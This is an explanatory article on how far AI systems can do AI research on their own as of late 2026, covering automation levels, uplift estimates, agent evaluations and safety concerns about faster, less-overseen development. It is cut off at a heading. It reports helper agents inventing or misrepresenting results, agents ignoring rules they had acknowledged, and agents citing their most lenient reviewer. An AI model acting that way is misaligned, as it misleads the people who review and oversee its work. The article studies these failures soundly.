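# Limits on autonomous AI research and what they mean for safety

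## What does it mean to say that AI cannot yet do AI research on its own?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that produces more capable AI models. It includes ideas, code, data, experiments and the large training runs that produce a finished model. A handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do this work at the frontier, and they now use their own best models to help build the next ones.

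AI now gives substantial help with AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model R&D. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), that means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that an outside review of the company had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

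As of late 2026, AI does an enormous amount of AI research but cannot yet do it on its own. Knowing what the work consists of helps explain how both can be true.

### One research cycle

Frontier companies mostly hire two sorts of people to do research, scientists and engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, roughly divides the work between them. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor running experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. The two jobs overlap and there is no agreed detailed map of the work, so the cycle below is a simplification. In an invented example, a team suspects that its next model would be better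 at mathematics if the training data had less junk in it.

Somebody first has to choose which of many possible research questions the team will spend a month on. This choice takes human judgement, which researchers often call taste, and almost no computing power.

The team next designs the experiment. It could train two small models that are identical except that one learns from filtered data, then compare them on mathematics problems. The team has to work out how small the models can be while still giving a meaningful result, how many repeats it needs to rule out luck, and whether any of the test problems already appear in the training data. This is still mostly thinking, but the answers determine how much the computing will cost.

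Then an engineer writes the code for the filter, the two training set-ups and the scoring. Toner and colleagues found that AI systems provide the most value in engineering, particularly in coding. The filter may well be an AI system too, since laboratories now use language models to grade training data at massive scale. Testing the code takes little computing power, although AI agents that write code also use some.

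Once the experiment is running, most of the work shifts from people to machines, which run for hours or days while a person occasionally checks that nothing has crashed. *Experiment compute* is the computing power used for trials like this one, as distinct from the computing power used to train the final model, and every team in the building wants more of it.

Interpreting the result requires human labour again. Suppose the filtered model scores three points higher. The filter may have worked, or it may have happened to keep text that resembles the test. Some companies use a stricter measure, the amount of computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of prediction error, and consider a filter worth using if it lowers that amount. Often researchers need to run the experiment again, which uses more compute.

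Finally, a few senior people decide what enters the next large training run. They must weigh the filter against changes from other teams, some of which may interfere with it, and a change that helped a small model may not help a large one. The decision takes them a few days, but it commits the company to a run that uses far more computing power than any single experiment, and the company doesn't have the resources for many bad runs.

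Around this cycle sits everything else a laboratory needs in order to exist: raising money, hiring, buying chips and keeping the data centres running.

### Full automation, partial automation and speed

*Full automation* means that AI systems carry out all of AI R&D, including the choice of what to work on, and need no human labour. A system that flawlessly ran every experiment people gave it would still fall short, because people would be choosing the experiments. Toner and colleagues rank the tasks, roughly from easiest to hardest, as engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to do all of these, including strategy and leadership.

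*Partial automation* is everything between full automation and no AI at all. AI systems do some tasks, alone or with people, while people remain necessary for others. It ranges from a chatbot that finds a bug to a company in which AI does 95% of the work and three people pick the projects.

Two further terms, which people often confuse, describe speed. *Uplift* is how much more work a person gets done with AI help than without it. *Acceleration* is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period.

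In the data filter example, suppose the engineer needs two days to write the code, five days to run the experiment, and one day to study the results, for a total of eight days. An AI assistant that cuts the coding to a quarter of a day gives her an eightfold uplift at coding, but the cycle still takes six and a quarter days, so it is only about 1.3 times as fast. She can use the saved time to start other experiments, but these need machines, and her colleagues, who have the same assistant, want machines for their own extra experiments. Even if the laboratory could run all the extra experiments, they would probably be worth less on average than the ones it was already running, because people tend to try their best ideas first.

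Real figures show the same gap. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, conducted the outside review of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before. METR gave the staff estimates very little weight, partly because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, one person's productivity gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

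A laboratory can also speed up for reasons other than AI, such as buying more chips, hiring more people or finding better data. The share of the speedup that comes from using AI is the *AI-attributable acceleration*, and it's much harder to estimate than the total.

The last term, *recursive self-improvement*, has the least settled meaning. The basic idea is that AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve the next ones. ABC News found that leading companies disagree on what counts. Some use the phrase for any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, others only for AI that does the whole job autonomously. The looser kind has existed for years, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out, because people already use one generation of models to write code for the next. Nobody has publicly shown AI doing the whole job autonomously.

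There may be no sharp line between AI that helps with research and AI that does it on its own. In September 2026, researchers in China proposed a five-level scale, from development led mostly by people to systems that improve how they improve themselves. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that on such a scale responsibility shifts gradually from people to AI, and there may never be an obvious last model that humans built. Companies that say recursive self-improvement has begun and critics who call it a fantasy often don't contradict each other, because they may disagree only about whether the term covers work that still involves people.

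### Three things people call a ceiling

The claim that AI research has a ceiling is also ambiguous. It can refer to what today's systems fail at, a bottleneck that better systems wouldn't remove, or the maximum score on a test. These meanings call for very different reactions.

Failures of today's AI systems are facts about particular models at a particular date. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an example from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers, but not the papers themselves, and had the human scientists grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at noticing that an approach had failed and starting over.

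That limit is real, but limits of this sort often shift. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI models were "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering tasks autonomously. By May 2026, as Salvaggio notes, Anthropic was claiming that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. This doesn't strictly refute Erdil, because writing code for people to check isn't the autonomy he had in mind, but "very far" now looks too strong.

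A lasting bottleneck, by contrast, remains even if the model gets cleverer. In the example above, a perfect researcher would still have to wait five days for the experiment. Erdil thinks automating research effort alone won't drive enormous progress, because testing ideas takes computing power. Tom Davidson, who studies these scenarios at the nonprofit Forethought, told Transformer that limited computing power was the strongest objection to a runaway process. He isn't sure the objection holds, because AI systems might find ways to get more out of the same chips. Others point to data. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argues that a model can reason flawlessly and get nowhere if it lacks facts about the world that only observation supplies. Davidson replies that AI research is a special case, because the laboratories themselves produce most of the data they need.

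If a model solves all twenty problems in a set, the set can't be used to measure how much better the next model is. This is called *saturation*, and on a graph it looks the same as progress levelling off. A model that saturates a test may still lack some of the abilities the test is meant to represent. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the two highest rungs of their ladder, ideas and strategy, so a model could reach the top score on every available test of AI R&D and still be unable to run a research programme. This may no longer be a remote possibility. A thread quoted in *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI developer's own safety document as placing all of its AI R&D tests close to saturation.

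It is hard to tell whether a model's current failure reflects a lasting bottleneck. When a model fumbles with a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress concludes that it lacks general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames bad software tooling that an engineer will soon fix. The absence of a visible bottleneck is also inconclusive because, as Toner and colleagues point out, the bottleneck may not exist or may not have started to slow progress yet.

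### Why safety researchers care

The worry that AI could design better AI dates back at least to the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good (1962) had already sketched a process in which people would build a machine with the mind of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

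Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a famous line, he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, included that condition when he quoted the line. Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to spread the term recursive self-improvement, ended his quotation just before it.

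The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement might be small or take a long time, and each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good also starts from a machine that is better than everyone at everything, so his argument doesn't cover the period when machines do only part of the work, which is where AI research is now.

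The modern version of the concern requires only that progress get much faster, not that Good's conclusion hold. Toner and colleagues separate two problems. As AI does more of the research, people understand and control less of it, because there is more output to review and less time to review it. And as capabilities arrive faster, everyone has less time to notice a dangerous one and respond. As an extreme case, Davidson thinks the top human researchers behind today's biggest innovations might number only in the double digits, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI system that matched them.

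Evaluation is already slow compared with development. METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from August to late October 2026, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training two new unreleased models over roughly the same period. METR had access to data on them, but a reviewer who could see only public models would have missed them. Laws change even more slowly, and Toner and colleagues note that the first transparency rules for frontier AI don't focus on signs of research automation. They think a large acceleration could therefore happen inside a company with few visible effects until its results suddenly became widespread. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely such scenarios are, but most agreed that an explosion is possible and that this possibility justifies preparing now.

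Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether the continuing need for human researchers slows dangerous progress. The second is whether partial automation speeds up that progress anyway. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it accused the company of missing this possibility. The third is whether a result just short of a threshold, the level at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards, is any evidence of safety. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning line.

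## Which parts of AI research can current systems do, and where do they fail?

AI systems do best on research tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. For example, Anthropic asks every new model to take code that trains a small AI model and make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic post about the company's own use of AI. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

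Claude's 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world gain. Engineers have presumably spent a long time improving the code for real training runs, so there is less waste to find. The comparison between models is more useful because they all face the same test, and their speedup grew about seventeenfold in eleven months. The comparison with people is less exact because Anthropic doesn't report what speedup a person would reach with a week instead of a day.

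### Tasks with a score

Speeding up code is easy to automate because a quick test shows whether each attempt worked. Suppose Claude rewrites one step of the training code. It runs the new version and keeps the change if the code is faster and still passes the checks. Otherwise, it discards the change and has lost only a little computing time. It can repeat this many times without a person reviewing any of the attempts, so it doesn't need to be very good at picking promising ideas if it tries enough of them.

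An automatic score also helps developers train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. This requires a reliable way to tell which attempts were good. A timer can do this for some tasks, but nobody has an equally reliable way to judge whether a research project was worthwhile.

Most tests of AI research ability use this kind of score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen tests and demonstrations, and people judged the output in only three. RE-Bench, one of the older ones, set seven research-engineering problems and compared agents with human experts under time limits. METR's tests, which measure how long a task AI can complete, include similar problems. One, described in *Understanding AI*, takes a human programmer about eight hours and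 involves speeding up a tool for testing financial trades without changing what the tool does.

Models have improved quickly on such tests. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Agents have also beaten human experts at optimising the training of a small language model and, in one alignment project, at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

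Debugging is a harder case, because the engineer often can't say in advance what the answer will look like. Anthropic sorts its staff's coding sessions with Claude by difficulty, and Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

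That is impressive, but a Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, and the mix of work that staff hand over can change from month to month. The task also has a clear end, because everyone can see when the jobs stop crashing. Much of research doesn't have one. In the data filter example, a program can measure how fast the filter runs, but somebody has to work out whether a three-point gain in mathematics is real and whether the idea deserves another month.

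### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tried to test this kind of work in the experiment that Salvaggio described, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer or remember it from training. The people who wrote the paper, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

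The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers could adjust by changing the model's weights. The other, largely from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models can lose accuracy unnoticed when new data differs from the old. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data changes harmlessly.

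For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, separate credit for specialised chips, its own computer and full web access. It could start other agents to help. The authors set the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped choose budgets big enough for a serious attempt.

Both agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. Eleven of the study's coauthors had predicted beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, and nine wrongly expected that they would.

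The research itself went badly. The agents began with reasonable ideas, which both sets of authors recognised as similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the first results were disappointing. The agent working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then argued that no alarm of the required kind could work, and spent most of its remaining time polishing a paper that made this argument.

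The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, objected that a few failed attempts can't show that nothing would work. The agent had also proposed a simpler alarm, which beat existing methods on artificial changes to the data. On real changes its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

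Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues mention one that scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and another that got into a major language conference with some human help on the manuscript. These successes are weaker evidence than they look, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the ones that get in, and reviewers with a few hours per paper often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. An author who has worked on the same question for months is much more likely than these reviewers to notice a paper's flaws.

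The experiment produced only two papers, too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. It does show that they can fail badly with plenty of money left, and the detailed logs give some idea of why. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They were also coauthors of the study, whose core team is openly sceptical that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews, so other experts can check the judgements.

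The most important gap may be that no human researcher tried the same questions under the same limits. The original researchers had much more time and computing power. A good doctoral student with six days might also have produced a paper that NeurIPS would reject. Kirgis and colleagues reply that lack of time wasn't the problem. They point out that both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and that the reviewers criticized which experiments the agents chose rather than how few they ran. That's a reasonable answer for these two papers, but a human comparison would have been better.

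To see whether a different model or software would do better, the team also gave the alarm question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding software. It made many of the same mistakes, including running experiments that were too small, and it found nothing new. It used a real dataset, though, whereas the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. The failures therefore aren't peculiar to one company's model, but they may not extend to the strongest models of the time, since the team couldn't test Anthropic's best.

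It is also unclear how much frontier model development depends on research like this. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that automating AI R&D may not require answering open-ended questions at all. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. If so, an agent that can't write a good NeurIPS paper could still do most of the work that improves the next model.

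### Measurements inside the companies

AI companies have tried to measure how much of that work AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced the R&D Automation Index, the source of the claim that Claude leads 26% of the company's model R&D. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

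The scale has six levels, from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it leads, doing most of a task while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution without any human involvement.

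Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborating level or above, but Claude was still working under close direction in most of Anthropic's AI R&D. Anthropic found no area of its work at AL5.

Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. A model may be too generous about work that another copy of it did, and written records can leave out a conversation in which a researcher rescued the project. Anthropic concedes that relying on AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise from almost nothing is probably too large for generous ratings to explain, especially if Anthropic rated both months in the same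 way, but the exact figure of 26% is much less reliable.

The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and speed up very little if those tasks weren't the ones limiting its pace. The figures are therefore compatible with AI helping to speed up the development of future models, but they are weaker evidence of it than Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* suggests in calling them the clearest sign yet. According to Globaia's summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the biggest contributions to model training still need people, although researchers described "signs of life" from AI working alone.

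In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it declared the goal met in *Research acceleration* (2026). The intern only has to handle well-defined tasks that people give it. OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured the results, so outsiders have to take the claim partly on trust. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028, though it would still work under human supervision.

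The same post includes a chart of how often agents succeeded at real tasks from OpenAI's researchers. An AI classifier sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person and judged the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for tasks of several lengths. But agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks. Over the last six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

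That figure covers only the successes. If agents succeeded at, say, 70% of such tasks, they would have finished fewer than 35% without help. This isn't comparable to Anthropic's 76%, because Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude needed no corrections, and the two companies sort tasks differently.

OpenAI's chart also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which is understandable because a success rate can't be calculated without knowing which tasks succeeded. But uncertain outcomes are especially common in open-ended research, where it may take months to learn whether an idea was any good. Like most benchmarks, the chart therefore probably covers the easier part of the job.

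OpenAI also classified its agents' output by type of work, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction while code, technical help and the monitoring of training runs all grew. Planning takes few words, so a small share of output could still have a large influence, but OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly interprets this as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

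### The abilities said to be missing

Anthropic says people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Others doubt that agents can stay reliable over weeks or will report their results honestly. The evidence for these weaknesses varies a lot.

There is little direct evidence on how well agents choose research problems. People chose the problem in the training-speed test and in both shadow evaluations, and the agents came up with decent ideas once they had it. People who work with agents every day think they can't choose problems well, which is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested this publicly.

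Anthropic has tested how well Claude models choose the next step in a research project. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed the models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model's idea was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the sample is small.

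These were all moments when the person had chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model with this record would be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but a poor replacement for one who is doing well. The comparison isn't quite fair in either set, because the judge could see where the person's choice had led, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion.

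Kirgis and colleagues give the best evidence of poor judgement about ambiguous results. Their agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. One AI reviewer objected that the personality traits were hand-picked, as Africa did. But the reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about equal weight. The agent working on the alarm paper revised it through ten rounds, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agent kept adding caveats and narrowing its claims when it should have gone back and tried something else.

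The agents were better at telling when a particular result was wrong. When a repeat experiment seemed to overturn the alarm agent's main finding, it checked the statistics and found a mistake. The personality agent ran a demanding test against a rival method and accepted that its main claim had failed. The agents had much more trouble telling when a whole project was going wrong. The study's coauthors disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an early belief.

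Training agents to satisfy the AI reviewers could solve the problem only if the reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers in the experiment were bad, so the results don't show whether the reviewers can tell good research from bad or would reject any paper.

The shadow evaluations lasted only six days, too short to test reliability over weeks, but the agents became unreliable well before the end. They acknowledged the rules on paper length and time for exploration, then ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues think instructions got lost when the software compressed the record of earlier work, which it does periodically because a model can hold only so much text at once. The software bug made this worse by forcing fourteen resets in one run and five in the other, but the team doubts that it mattered much, since the run with fewer resets had the same failings.

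The agents also used time and money badly. One of the Claude agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, right after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. Neither model seems able to gauge what fits into a week-long project the way a person can.

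The agents reported their results much more honestly than the coauthors had predicted. Seven of eleven coauthors expected the agents to cherry-pick results or keep rerunning the statistics until something looked significant, and four expected them to misreport or lie about whether an experiment had worked. The team searched the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. The agents started with exciting claims and gave them up when the data didn't support them.

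In five cases a helper agent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five. Both main agents also relied on the most lenient of their outside reviewers and cited its approval in their final reports. The alarm paper claimed far more than its experiments supported, although that looks more like bad reasoning than deceit. The agents knew that they were being evaluated, which may have improved their behaviour. On this evidence, dishonesty didn't make the research fail, but it would be rash to assume that agents report honestly when they haven't been told to check results or that anyone will review their work.

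### Which failures are shrinking

Anthropic has published several measurements over time, which give some idea of how quickly the limits are moving.

| Ability | Earlier result | Later result | What judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | About 3x, May 2025 | About 52x, April 2026 | Timer and correctness checks |
| Reproducing published results (CORE-Bench) | Roughly 20%, 2024 | Saturated fifteen months later | Automatic scoring |
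| Succeeding in open-ended coding sessions | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | A Claude model |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher who went astray | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | A Claude model |
| Leading AI R&D work at Anthropic | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Claude models |

The fastest clearly measured progress is in engineering and in tasks that can be scored automatically. Judgement about what to do next has improved more slowly, and the evidence for that improvement is weaker because another Claude did the grading. OpenAI's rising success rates on researchers' tasks are consistent with this pattern.

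Nobody has published a comparable series for the failures that made the two papers fail, but Kirgis and colleagues found that more reasoning helped. In trial runs with the model's extended reasoning turned off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team didn't bother the original authors with them. With reasoning turned up, the reading and writing improved, but the agents still gave up on good ideas too early and stuck with bad ones. The team also asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to redesign the agent's instructions and tools to prevent this, but it made much the same mistake by making sweeping changes based on a single example.

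Other tests point to similar weaknesses. Researchers at Epoch AI had several frontier models play a complex board game thirty times, with a notepad for recording lessons, and the models didn't improve. In PostTrainBench, a test in which agents improve small language models, GPT-5.5 stopped before its time was up and needed repeated prompting to continue.

Anthropic thinks research taste might be another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, like explaining jokes. It also admits that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The record so far slightly favours the first view, because confident claims about what models can't do have turned out wrong. But explaining a joke takes seconds, and developers can collect millions of examples. A research project takes months and often ends without agreement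 on whether it was a good idea, so models have much less to learn from.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Opus 5 would be the most informative, since it is a newer version of the model that failed. A poor result from Fable 5 would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic limited its abilities in frontier AI R&D.

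## How can research speed up while people still do part of the work?

An AI agent that can't write a publishable paper can still save a researcher days of coding. How much this speeds up the whole job depends heavily on the work the agent doesn't do. Engineers have a standard formula for this, Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here *s* is the share of the original working time spent on tasks AI can speed up, and *k* is how many times faster those tasks become. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, takes as long as before.

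If a project needs 100 hours of work and AI makes half of it 12 times as fast, those 50 hours shrink to about 4. With the other 50 unchanged, the project takes about 54 hours, a speed-up of 1.85. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 hours, so the speed-up can't exceed 2. But if AI makes nine tenths of the work 12 times as fast, the project takes 17.5 hours, a speed-up of 5.7. In this example, extending AI to more tasks helps far more than making it even faster at the tasks it already does. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real laboratory.

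The share *s* is hard to estimate. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI about how they spend their time. They described planning and choosing hypotheses as vital but quick, while engineering and debugging took much of their time. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a complex training method. Two who worked on large experiments also put a lot of effort into scheduling and monitoring jobs. Some accounts suggested that agents able to implement a well-defined experiment and fix a hard bug could automate half of researchers' hours.

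Half is therefore a reasonable illustrative figure, but it relies on eight people who described their work from memory in 2024. The share also varies by role, since the more senior people did less engineering themselves.

The interviews also suggest that the most important tasks aren't always the ones that limit speed. If choosing a good question takes two of a project's hundred hours, people can keep doing it and the project could still, in principle, go up to 50 times as fast, though at that speed they would spend all their working time choosing questions.

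### When researchers change what they work on

Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become faster to do. In a note from May, METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and pull requests (sets of code changes that colleagues review). Each document or pull request takes her an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time she needs for a pull request.

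Her old workload now takes six hours instead of eight, which makes her 1.33 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. But she still works eight hours and splits them evenly, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI, this would have taken her twelve hours, so by this measure she is 1.5 times as fast. That overstates the gain, because she didn't think the four extra pull requests were worth writing when they took an hour each. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two figures, at about 1.41 in this example.

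The gap between the two figures grows as AI gets faster. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the figures are 1.67 and 3, and the gain in value is 2.24. A company that asks its staff how long their current work would have taken without AI gets the higher figure, 3.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe an extreme case they call "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Claude cut the work from months to minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. Tasks like these may inflate the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report.

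How much people gain by shifting their time depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because a second left shoe is useless without a right one. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses both examples and applies the idea to coding and the rest of a researcher's job. These are like shoes if every experiment needs a fixed amount of thought, but more like butter and margarine if a researcher can test ten versions of an idea instead of working out in advance which is best.

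Kwa's formula for a researcher who divides her time as well as possible is

speed-up = (s × k^(σ−1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity. At zero, this is Amdahl's law. At exactly 1, where the formula as written breaks down, the speed-up is k^s. The table applies it to a researcher who used to spend half her time on tasks that AI speeds up.

| Elasticity | AI makes these tasks 12 times as fast | AI makes these tasks instant |
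|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.85x | 2x |
| 0.5 | 2.4x | 4x |
| 1 | 3.5x | No limit |
| 2 | 6.5x | No limit |

The same AI, with the same abilities, could make a researcher anywhere from 1.85 to 6.5 times as productive, depending on how easily she can substitute one task for another. How she divides her time would give a clue to this elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 2, she would spend 92% of her time on the tasks that AI speeds up, and at 0.5 only 22%.

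Kwa uses the formula to interpret Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half their time and the new code is as useful per line as the old, he gets an uplift of about 2.8 for almost any plausible elasticity. If coding were a poor substitute for other work, researchers would have spent less of their time on it, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to yield 8 times the code. The gain per hour must have been smaller if coding were a good substitute, because researchers would have moved time into it. At a factor of 8, this difference in hourly gains nearly cancels the direct effect of substitutability on the uplift.

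The assumption about usefulness is the weak point. AI may write more lines to do the same thing, or researchers may be producing code that hardly matters. Kwa's estimate drops to around 2 after a rough correction for wordiness and for AI speeding up routine code the most. His central guess is 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with the model.

### Waiting for the machines

A more productive researcher still has to run experiments. The simplest way to include this is to assume that progress depends on research labour and experiment compute in equal parts:

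progress = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

If AI makes labour 1.85 times as productive and the amount of compute doesn't change, progress is √1.85, or about 1.36, times as fast. The 5.7-fold speed-up falls to about 2.4-fold. These figures are also illustrations, and they assume that labour and compute have equal exponents.

The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so labour can partly replace compute. This is somewhat plausible because researchers with more time can design smaller experiments and check their code before running it. But the true elasticity may be lower. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's point that one estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, but Davidson thinks labour and compute replace each other more easily in AI research.

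The disagreement matters much more for forecasts of full automation than for the effect of today's assistants. With an elasticity of 0.7 and the same equal weights, the speed-up of 1.36 falls only to 1.33. But if labour became 100 times as productive, the simple model would make progress 10 times as fast, while an elasticity of 0.7 would make it only 3.7 times as fast. At that elasticity, progress could never be more than about 5 times as fast, however productive labour became.

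Growing compute would also speed up research, even if AI gave no help. Kwa says compute is tripling every year.

### What a true fourfold uplift would imply

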